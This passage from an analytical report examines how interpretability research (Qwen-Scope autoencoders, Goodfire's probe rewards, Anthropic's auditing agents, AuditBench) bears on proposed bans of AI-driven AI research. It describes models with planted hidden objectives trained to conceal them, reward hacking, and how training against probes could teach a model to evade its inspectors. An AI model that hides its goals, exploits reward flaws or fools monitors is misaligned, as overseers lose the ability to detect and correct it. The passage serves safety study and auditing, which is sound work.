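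This rule fits most of the cases better than a ban on changing weights. It would allow ROME's false facts, the swap of "Texas" for "California", and the experiment in which Haklay and colleagues exchanged the weights of two attention heads. But it would cover the permanent corrections in Barez's research agenda, and Vitenko's method if a company used it in a product. Inspectors could check part of it by comparing the weights a company runs with those it has declared, but they would also need to examine the software, because steering leaves the weights unchanged.

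"Deployed" would have to include use inside the company. A developer that steered a model to reason better and then set it to work on AI research would be doing what the bans aim to prevent, even if no customer ever used it.

"Kept" is harder to define. The direction for Vitenko's small model is a list of only 2,048 numbers, so a laboratory could delete the steered model, save the list, and recreate the effect at any time. Vitenko also transferred the direction to much larger models, so the rule would have to cover directions as well as models. It would also have to cover some outputs, because Vitenko trained further models on text the steered model had written, and a company could do the same after deleting the steered model.

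A rule about keeping models cannot cover what the researchers learned. Even if Venhoff and colleagues had deleted every direction they trained, an engineer could still use their conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. The researchers expect this idea to help develop reasoning models more efficiently.

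## Qwen-Scope, a developer's use of features to improve its models

Venhoff and Vitenko steered models that other organisations had built. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has tried similar methods on its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, argues that researchers mostly find, inspect and label features without connecting them to model development. The paper presents sparse autoencoders as tools for developing models.

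### What Alibaba released

The release has 14 groups of autoencoders for seven models with between 1.7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each group has one autoencoder for every layer of its model, for a total of 544. The engineers trained each one on the model's activity after that layer as the model processed text from Qwen's own training data. According to Alibaba Cloud, they used 500 million tokens of text, a hundredth of what Fu and colleagues used for each of their small H3 models.

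These autoencoders keep the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, with no penalty for using features. Each has between 32,000 and 128,000 features in total.

Six of the seven models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that instruction-tuned models are closer to what people use, and that Qwen's private training data makes the autoencoders harder to reproduce. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied one of the autoencoders to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the release, and it explained only about half the variance in the model's activity. An intervention on features chosen with it still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested, so an autoencoder that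 reconstructs activity poorly can still contain features that work for steering.

### Unwanted Chinese

Multilingual models sometimes mix words from another language into an answer. In one example from the Qwen Team, an English prompt led to an answer with Chinese in it. The engineers ranked the features by how active they had been, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and subtracted it while the model answered again. The new answer was entirely in English. In a second example, they added a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in the older literary style. Both are single cases without benchmark scores.

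In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) had already studied this fault at Alibaba. They found that the Chinese feature grows stronger over the few tokens before a model switches to Chinese. Subtracting the feature just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature made little difference. But the subtraction had to be large, which can damage the model's other abilities, and it has to be repeated every time the model runs.

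They therefore moved the correction into fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of max(0, f − a)

Here f is the strength of the Chinese feature at a token, a is its average strength in the language of the text, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Strength is measured before the autoencoder sets weak or negative values to zero. If a is −2 for English text, a token where f is 1 adds 3 to the sum, and a token where f is −4 adds nothing. The model learns to keep the Chinese feature low when it writes English, and the autoencoder is no longer needed once training ends.

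Deng and colleagues tried this on five models, with three unwanted languages and two sizes of training set. In 23 of the 30 combinations, the penalty cut unwanted switching by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The fault was already rare, however. These are the shares of answers with unwanted Chinese in the two Qwen models, using the smaller training set:

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
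|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68% | 0.83% |
| Penalty on the probability of Chinese tokens | 0.49% | 0.76% |
| Penalty on the Chinese feature | 0.31% | 0.62% |

The method in the middle row needs no interpretability, since it only makes Chinese tokens less likely. Looking inside the model helped more, but the difference was small for the larger model, with about six bad answers in a thousand instead of about eight.

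The penalty had mixed effects on Qwen3-8B's general benchmark scores, although the Qwen Team writes that it maintains or slightly improves performance. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52.2% to 50.1%, and its score on a test of common sense fell from 42.5% to 39.6%. Its coding score rose from 95.9% to 98.3%, and the other four scores moved by half a point or less. The penalty repairs a flaw in the product and has no obvious bearing on safety.

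Anthropic dealt with a similar fault when Claude answered English prompts in Russian, and an AI's explanations led people there to bad training data. People at Alibaba already knew what the fault was. They found the right feature by subtracting each feature's mean activity on other languages from its mean activity on Chinese, which didn't require a language model to describe anything.

### Bad examples for reinforcement learning

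The Qwen Team first hoped to use steering to produce better answers for training a model. This did not work because steering alone could not make the model solve problems that need several exact steps. Steering could also make the writing less fluent, and the model might have picked up that flaw in training.

The engineers then used steering to produce a bad behavior, endless repetition, in which a model writes the same passage over and over. Models rarely do this during reinforcement learning, so they get little training against it. To find the relevant features, the engineers compared a token's first appearance in a loop with its last and looked for the features that had grown most. Adding these features to normal answers caused loops, and subtracting them from looping answers reduced the repetition.

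A penalty like the one for Chinese would have been risky here, because the same features were active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as quoting the options in a multiple-choice question.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The engineers steered one answer in every group towards repetition. Suppose three ordinary answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, while the steered answer gets stuck repeating itself and scores 0. The average is 0.75, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the repetitive one less likely. If all four had been correct, their scores would all have matched the average and the model would have learned nothing from them.

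The researchers tested three models on about 10,000 prompts. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and to a much lower level. The effects on other abilities were mixed, apart from a consistent rise on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages:

| Model | Before | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After training with steered bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
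| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.8% | 46.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

This is the best evidence in the report for a capability gain. The Qwen Team does not explain the gain. The models may have got stuck less often before reaching an answer, or the steered failures may have let them keep learning from problems they could already solve. In the second case, any reliable way of producing a bad answer might have helped, even without features. All three models also scored 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points lower on following instructions than before reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team concludes that the method does not improve general ability uniformly.

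Here too, comparisons of activity identified the features, without written descriptions.

### Writing the missing training data

Language models interpreted features in one of Qwen's experiments, which produced training data for safety. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples, but it is hard to collect examples of every unusual kind of request. The Qwen Team used features to find the kinds that were missing from the examples.

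Each feature at one layer of Qwen3-8B had a description like those explainer models write. A judge model used the descriptions to score each feature's relevance to safety. The engineers then looked for relevant features that never activated on a sample of existing safety data. For each of these, a language model turned the description into a request, rewrote the request in disguised forms, and wrote a suitable answer, either a refusal or ordinary help. The engineers kept an example only if it activated the intended feature.

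The finished examples activated 99.74% of the target features. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the engineers had discarded every example that missed its target. A better test is how models behave after training on the data. All the models in this table also had the same 50,000 general examples:

| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy | GSM8K |
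|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 79.0% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 73.7% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 74.5% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 77.0% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 82.6% |

The Qwen Team presents the rise in accuracy from 72% to 77.75% as an improvement in safety. But the accuracy score gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests:

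accuracy = 100% − (harmful requests that succeeded + harmless requests refused) / 2

Compared with training on the other synthetic data, training on the feature-based data cut wrongful refusals by 15.5 percentage points, but the model also failed to refuse 4 percentage points more of the harmful requests. The whole gain therefore comes from refusing less. Users would find this model more helpful, but someone worried only about misuse would prefer the one trained on the other data.

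Alibaba Cloud says the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient, which fits the comparison between 8,000 examples and 120,000. The two sets lead to similar safety accuracy, but the model trained on 120,000 examples scored 5.5 points higher on school maths and 5.2 points lower on following instructions. The project had a safety purpose, but its result is partly a cost saving and partly a more useful product.

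The idea came from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, who had used it for more than safety. They measured how well a set of training data covers a task:

coverage = relevant features active in the training data / relevant features active in a large reference set

If the reference set activates 200 relevant features and the training data activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The other 50 features become topics for new examples. GPT-4o mini summarised the features and judged which were relevant, and people checked its judgements.

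Training on 2,000 synthetic examples raised a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of instruction-following from 1.8% to 21.3%, compared with 11.1% for the best rival method. This gain is much larger than any in Qwen's report, but it may partly reflect style, because another AI chose the winners, and Li and colleagues had told the model that wrote the training answers to be detailed and to use headings and bullet points. On school maths, the same approach raised three models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and gains on coding problems ranged from zero to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on circuits spread over many layers, which a single layer's features cannot capture.

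They also tried repeating the process, which they call self-improvement. After training a model to detect toxic requests, they found 113 relevant features it still lacked, generated examples for them and trained it again. Its score on the task rose from 61.1 to 64.2 out of 100. People set up both rounds, and two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue. But AI systems had described the features, chosen the relevant ones and written the examples, so little of the cycle depended on a person.

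A finding about one company's model can improve another company's model, which matters for any rule that treats companies separately. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model to detect toxic requests, features taken from a Llama model improved it by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points more than its own features did, even though the Llama model was worse at the task.

### Cheaper choices of data and tests

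The remaining applications do not change Qwen's weights. In one, the engineers built a detector of toxic text from a few features. They scored each feature by the share of toxic texts in which it was active minus the share of clean texts in which it was active. A feature active in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.75. The detector classifies a text as toxic if any of the top-scoring features is active anywhere in it.

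In English, this simple rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen models tested. Those scores are for the best layer, which the engineers identified from the test results, but they could usually find a layer about as good using a statistic calculated beforehand. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the rule kept about 99% of its full performance. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

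The result is a safety tool that needs few resources and can show which feature caused each decision. Whether it beats an ordinary classifier is less clear, because the Qwen Team does not report an ordinary classifier's results on the same examples. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an experiment in which autoencoder features lost much of their apparent advantage once the classifiers they were compared with could combine activity from the whole text.

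Features can also help a developer choose which existing examples to train on. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) picked 100 examples that strongly expressed the main features of a dataset. It chose the features using only statistics and looked up their descriptions afterwards. A Qwen model trained on these examples won 13.7% of comparisons on a test of instruction-following, against 12.2% after training on the whole dataset. But 100 random examples gave 12.0%, and two selection methods that don't use features gave 14.8% and 15.6%. Features are one workable way to train on fewer examples, with no clear advantage over the others.

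Qwen's last application reduces the cost of testing. Developers compare many versions of a model while they build it, and running every benchmark on every version is expensive. Some questions add little because a model that can solve a similar question can probably solve them too. The Qwen Team's example is a pair of problems, one about the percentage of thread spools that are blue and the other about the percentage of socks that are red.

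The engineers recorded which features each question activated and calculated

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features the whole benchmark activates, and each c is the average share of those features that a random sample of that many questions activates. Take a benchmark of two questions that both activate "ratio" and "percentage". One question already covers everything, so the score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If the second question activates "triangle" and "area" instead, one question covers half the features, and the score is (0.5 + 1) / 4, or about 0.38.

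The Qwen Team checked the measure using 26 model versions that differed in training length and data mix. It tested how well small samples of each benchmark's questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those versions. Across 17 benchmarks, redundancy measured this way had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the original measure. Benchmark size alone does not explain the correlation, since one benchmark with over 26,000 questions had relatively low redundancy.

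The same method can compare two benchmarks. A harder maths benchmark activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of the harder benchmark's features. The Qwen Team concludes that a developer who uses the harder benchmark can drop GSM8K with little loss.

This saves money for engineers who want to rank versions of a model. It is less useful to safety evaluators, because a dangerous fault may appear on only a few questions, which a small sample could miss. A rule exempting work that only reads a model's internals would allow all of this analysis, even though the main purpose of the analysis is to make development cheaper.

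### An engine of improvement

Qwen's results support a smaller claim than Alibaba Cloud's conclusion that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". The engineers made two rare faults less frequent, reduced wrongful refusals, and found more efficient ways to classify text and compare benchmarks. They tried to steer a model towards better reasoning but failed. The rise in maths scores after reinforcement learning might be an improvement beyond repairing faults, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the features from that of simply adding bad answers. The Qwen Team does not report training any released Qwen model in these ways.

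A developer that can find the feature behind each new fault, and turn it into a penalty or a set of examples, may steadily improve its models through small repairs, without any large advance. People at Alibaba chose which faults to work on and usually identified the features using averages and counts. A ban on using powerful AI for AI research would not have affected most of this work. It would have most affected the safety data, for which language models described the features, judged them and wrote the examples.

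That project would also pass a purpose test, even though its main effect was a more helpful model. The Qwen Team included something like a purpose test in its report, forbidding the use of interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". But anyone can download the autoencoders, and Alibaba has no obvious way to find out what people do with them.

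## Goodfire's use of internal features as training rewards

Alibaba's engineers reduced unwanted Chinese text in a model's output by adding a penalty on one feature to its training loss. At Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues went further in *Features as Rewards* (2026), using a model's internal activity as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Reinforcement learning works well for maths and code because software can check answers instantly. Checking the facts in a biography takes a person, or an AI with a search engine, and both are too slow and expensive to use millions of times during training.

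Checking a model's statements against its own internal activity takes less compute. Earlier research had found signals inside language models that distinguish true statements from invented ones, even when the model writes the invented one. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, suggests some reasons a model might not use these signals. Models need to be able to make things up, for instance in fiction. Earlier training may also have rewarded confident answers, or the parts of the model that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that state it.

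### How a probe becomes a reward

A probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from a model's activity. In its simplest form, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is one number in the model's activity, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If p is the probability that a claim is false, then p is 50% when the total s is 0 and 88% when s is 2. Goodfire's probes are somewhat larger and combine activity from several words.

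In the experiment, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about five million claims from the answers and checked them with web searches. It found no support for 23% of them, or about 15 claims per answer, and Prasad and colleagues count these as hallucinations. They used Gemini's labels to train one probe to find claims in a text and another to estimate whether each claim is false. A third probe grades Gemma's corrections of false claims, and a fourth grades its retractions, in which Gemma withdraws a claim without replacing it.

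During training, Gemma answers a question and the probes flag any claim that they rate at least 70% likely to be false. Gemma then makes 32 attempts to deal with the flagged claim. In one answer, Gemma credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, when the correct number is 7. With four attempts and invented probe readings, the rewards might look like this:

| Attempt | Probe's reading | Reward | Reward minus the average (0.45) |
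|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the number to 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| Changes the number to 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Withdraws the number | 0.92 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Stands by 12 | none | 0 | −0.45 |

As in Qwen's experiment with repetition, training favours attempts that score above the group's average. The reward for a retraction is the probe's reading multiplied by 0.65, since retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Gemma gets no reward for vague attempts and a small penalty for unreadable ones.

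A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt, and the probes read that copy's activity rather than the activity of the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it writes.

### Where the 58% comes from

After training, the probes can also run while the model answers users. When they flag a claim, the model inserts a correction or retraction into its answer and continues from there. These are the results on 999 new questions, calculated from the paper's detailed figures:

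| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Original Gemma with probes and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma with probes and inserted corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts at each correction | 7.4 | 58% |

The headline figure of 58% therefore describes a trained model with probes attached. Only 10 percentage points come from the change to the model's ordinary answers. Another 35 come from the model making fewer false claims once its answer contains a correction, and the last 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves. The trained model made about 63 claims per answer, almost exactly as many as before, so the 10% did not come from saying less. Inserting corrections reduced the number of claims to 59.

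Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the results, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both the labels and the grades. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model almost never did, presumably because training did not reward standing by a claim. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, the text went badly wrong. In one such answer, about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly said that it did not know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

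The trained Gemma model scored within one percentage point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks. On the tenth, a test of general knowledge called MMLU, it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The model became more reliable in long answers but showed no sign of a wider gain in capability.

Extra computation at run time helped the original model much more than the trained one. With a single attempt, the original Gemma properly corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims that the probes caught. Using the probes to choose from 256 attempts doubled this to 34%. Choosing by Gemma's own ratings of its attempts, from 1 to 10, gave only 22%, so the probes found information in the model's activity that its own scores did not reflect. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt rate to 52%, and choosing from 32 attempts then added only about three percentage points.

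Other kinds of training did worse in early trials. Gemma hallucinated more when the researchers used its own scores as the reward. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections barely increased the share of claims the model fixed.

Grading with the probes cost $3,818 for the first 300 steps of training, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064. This leaves out the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost very roughly $60,000 at the same price per search request. Including them makes grading the first training run about five times cheaper with the probes, rather than ninety times. Later runs would save more because a developer can reuse the probes.

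### Intentional design

Goodfire presents the experiment as the first demonstration of a larger programme. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, describes ordinary training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Under "intentional design", developers would see what a model was about to learn from each example and decide which parts it should learn.

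McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach it both habits. To separate them, Goodfire looks at how training would push the model's activity, and calculates how much of the push belongs to each sparse autoencoder feature:

share = average over all tokens of f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the push. The product d · g is large when d and g point the same way. Suppose the push at one token is (0.6, 0.8). An arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 gets a share of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and a pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 1 gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Automated labels identify which feature represents arithmetic and which represents pirates.

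A developer could then ask for the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate part of the push fails, because the data still favour pirate talk and the model learns it through other components. McGrath's principle is to change what the training process favours instead of fighting the process. A published technique called inoculation prompting does this for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. The developer tells the model during training that such exploits are allowed, so that using one does not teach it to ignore its instructions. Goodfire says it has other methods but has not published all of them. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath gave commercial and safety reasons for holding some work back.

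People could not review millions of updates, so a language model would, following a written description of how the finished model should behave. AI systems would then be interpreting a model as part of its training.

McGrath expects the approach to give a "dramatically better return to scale", but for now it often requires extra computation. The hoped-for saving would come from learning more from each example. In the interview, McGrath described a model that learns from one example what would otherwise take 100. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. If post-training used half of a developer's computation, a hundredfold saving there would cut the total roughly in half. That equals about eight months of ordinary progress, based on the draft treaty's estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed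 threefold each year. A developer could also use the saved computation to teach the model more.

None of this has been demonstrated yet. The hallucination experiment made rewards cheaper, but it used a standard form of reinforcement learning and did not select what the model learned from each example. McGrath also writes that Goodfire wants to advance science and alignment, not to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. But if the method made training much more efficient, companies with other aims would want it too. Goodfire already advertises a platform that lets customers "make targeted interventions to improve performance".

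### Training a model to evade its inspectors

Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model on the readings of an interpretability tool. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects deception, and a developer penalises the model whenever the probe gives a high reading. The model can avoid the penalty by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways that the probe misses. The probe gives a low reading in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

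Goodfire's main protection against the model learning to fool the probe is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. If the probe read the model being trained, and the developer trained directly through the probe, each update could be calculated to shift the model's internal activity in exactly the way that changes the reading. McGrath said in the interview that this approach fails almost at once. With the frozen copy, the model receives only a score for its text, and in this experiment learning to write better corrections seems to have been easier than learning to fool the probe.

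The limited results support this. The probes caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. The grading probes also worked as well on the trained model's activity as on the original's, although training had used their scores as rewards. But the researchers trained only one model, to correct one fault. McGrath said they stopped because the model became incoherent with further training, so nobody knows whether the probes would have failed later. The researchers could also check the results with web searches, which can't reveal whether a model has a hidden motive.

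In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models. He defends only a design modelled on the human brain, which he says stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. For example, people feel distress when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, and the distress changes what they want without directly changing the belief. An AI built this way could receive rewards based on its beliefs without the training making those beliefs unreadable.

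Goodfire's frozen copy is partly similar to this, since the reward cannot change the activity that the probes read. But Byrnes later conceded that if a model happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, the reward will make it do so more often. Freezing the copy does not prevent this, because false text that fools the copy's probe still earns a reward.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a Google DeepMind researcher makes a broader case for studying these methods. The researcher argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures break more easily than external ones. The researcher worries more about retraining the probe as the model changes than about keeping it fixed, because retraining may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. After training with a fixed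 probe, a developer can probably build a new one that works.

Critics in the comments replied that safety researchers need a detector that has never been used in training. One feared that companies would adopt any internal reward that seemed to stop reward hacking, without checking whether the model had merely learned to hide it. This is plausible, because a company benefits as soon as it releases a model that appears well behaved, but may not notice the damage to its detectors until much later.

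McGrath said in the interview that nobody should use these techniques to train the most advanced models until researchers had tested whether auditors could still find the models' faults. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, advised against using them to make a model less deceptive at the current level of understanding. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, though McGrath admits that tools relying on the same assumptions may fail together.

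### One method for honesty and for skill

Other researchers already use internal activity to improve reasoning. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell correct from incorrect maths reasoning in a Llama model with about 80% accuracy. It used this finding to develop a way of choosing the best of several answers with little compute. *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses internal activity as a reward during training. When several attempts at a problem are correct, the model gets a higher reward if its activity at a chosen point is similar across them. The paper contrasts this with a method called CRAFT, which uses internal activity to separate safe from unsafe reasoning.

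A developer could redirect Goodfire's method from honesty to problem-solving by keeping most of the software and training the probes on different labels. The method is limited to qualities that a probe can detect reliably, but these include some of the most useful ones. Prasad and colleagues list two further targets. One is reducing sycophancy, which is often a safety goal. The other is shortening a model's code or reasoning without hurting its performance, which would make the model cheaper to run.

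A purpose test would exempt training against deception but not training for tidier code. Yet the Google DeepMind researcher suspects that training purely for capabilities harms auditing less than training for safety does, and Balsam's advice is consistent with this. A purpose test could therefore favour the uses most likely to damage the tools auditors depend on. The researcher also counts preventing reward hacking as both safety and capabilities work, so some projects would fit both categories.

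An activity test could exempt probes that monitor a model and regulate probes that supply training rewards. This would preserve much of the benefit in Goodfire's case, since the original Gemma with probes attached made 31% fewer false claims without any change to its weights. But the rule would have to define a probe carefully. The same researcher points out that a conventional reward model, which developers use to predict how people would rate an answer, is essentially a language model with a probe on its last layer. A broad definition would therefore cover ordinary training, though developers could easily design around one that was too narrow.

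Ban RSI's proposal would probably have allowed the hallucination experiment without an exemption, because people designed the experiment and the AI that checked the facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is weaker than today's best models. Intentional design would need an exemption if a more powerful AI reviewed the updates. Even if that AI only read labels and chose among them, its choices would determine what the next model learned.

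## Agents that audit other models

Goodfire's researchers knew which fault they wanted to correct before they trained their probes, but developers often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. They have begun to use auditing agents to find out. An agent questions the model, and may also inspect its features or search its training data. It forms a hypothesis about the fault, tests it with more questions and writes a report.

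### A model with a secret

Researchers can test an auditor only on a model whose fault they already know. Anthropic trained such a model for a game in which four teams of researchers had to work out its hidden objective.

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that doesn't exist. The supposed paper listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why. To win, an auditor must discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

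Three of the four human teams won the auditing game. A person can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. An AI agent can start each game with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and see whether the tool helps it win more often.

### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents. One of them, the investigator, studies a single model in depth, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model.

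A single investigator won the Haiku game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone might explain much of the increase, since four independent runs, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one win about 43% of the time. But the combined system also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which gets harder with more runs.

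The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and writes and runs a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts for a person to read. Anthropic also used it on Claude 4, and it found a tendency the company called "spiritual bliss".

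The investigator's scores may be too high because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. Planted faults may also differ from the ones that arise by accident in real models.

### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the investigator succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as Haiku, including the invented Oxford documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a roundabout way of searching the documents.

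In their own version of the game, they trained the interpretability tools only on generic text and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Natural language autoencoders did help, but an auditor that could not see the training data still won at most 15% of the time. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the explanations of Haiku's activity, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

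The tool helped the auditor connect an odd habit to its cause but did not help it find many more such habits. Parts of the result are fragile. Explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also widened the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old scheme undervalued.

Training data could be just as revealing. When the auditor had all the training data, it mostly searched data from the later stages, where it expected the fault to be. When it had only the text from the first stage, it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. In that setting, the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit.

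### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing more broadly than a single model with one secret would. It contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and writing flawed reward functions, the formulas that score a model during training.

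The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training gave a model corrected answers to imitate, and the stronger version also gave it confessions to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two versions of the training against confessing, there were 56 models.

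The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model decided that any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one further tool:

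| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. A model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as an assistant may reveal it under these methods. The helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all. Without the helper, the auditor used the tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never tried it.

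Five tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

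Across all 56 models, the five tools together made almost no difference. Honesty steering accounts for much of that, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor. Without it, the tools would average about three points better than chat alone.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one of the easier targets, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with text completion with a helper. In another case, the auditor saw features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests. It did not know how to use this evidence, asked the model general questions about puzzles, and missed the cheating.

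These figures depend partly on how much help the auditor had. The auditor could use the helper model to test its hypotheses, while three of the internal tools read the target model's activity on 50 fixed, generic prompts. Text completion also suited the models trained on documents, with a success rate above 80% on them. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

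AuditBench tested whether the auditor could identify what a model does, which conversation can often show. Anthropic's game also required auditors to explain why the model does it, and access to internals or training data mattered much more there. This evidence suggests that an auditor can find many faults without looking inside a model but has more difficulty explaining them. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the internal tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the quality of the surrounding software to matter less as agents improve.

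### Petri

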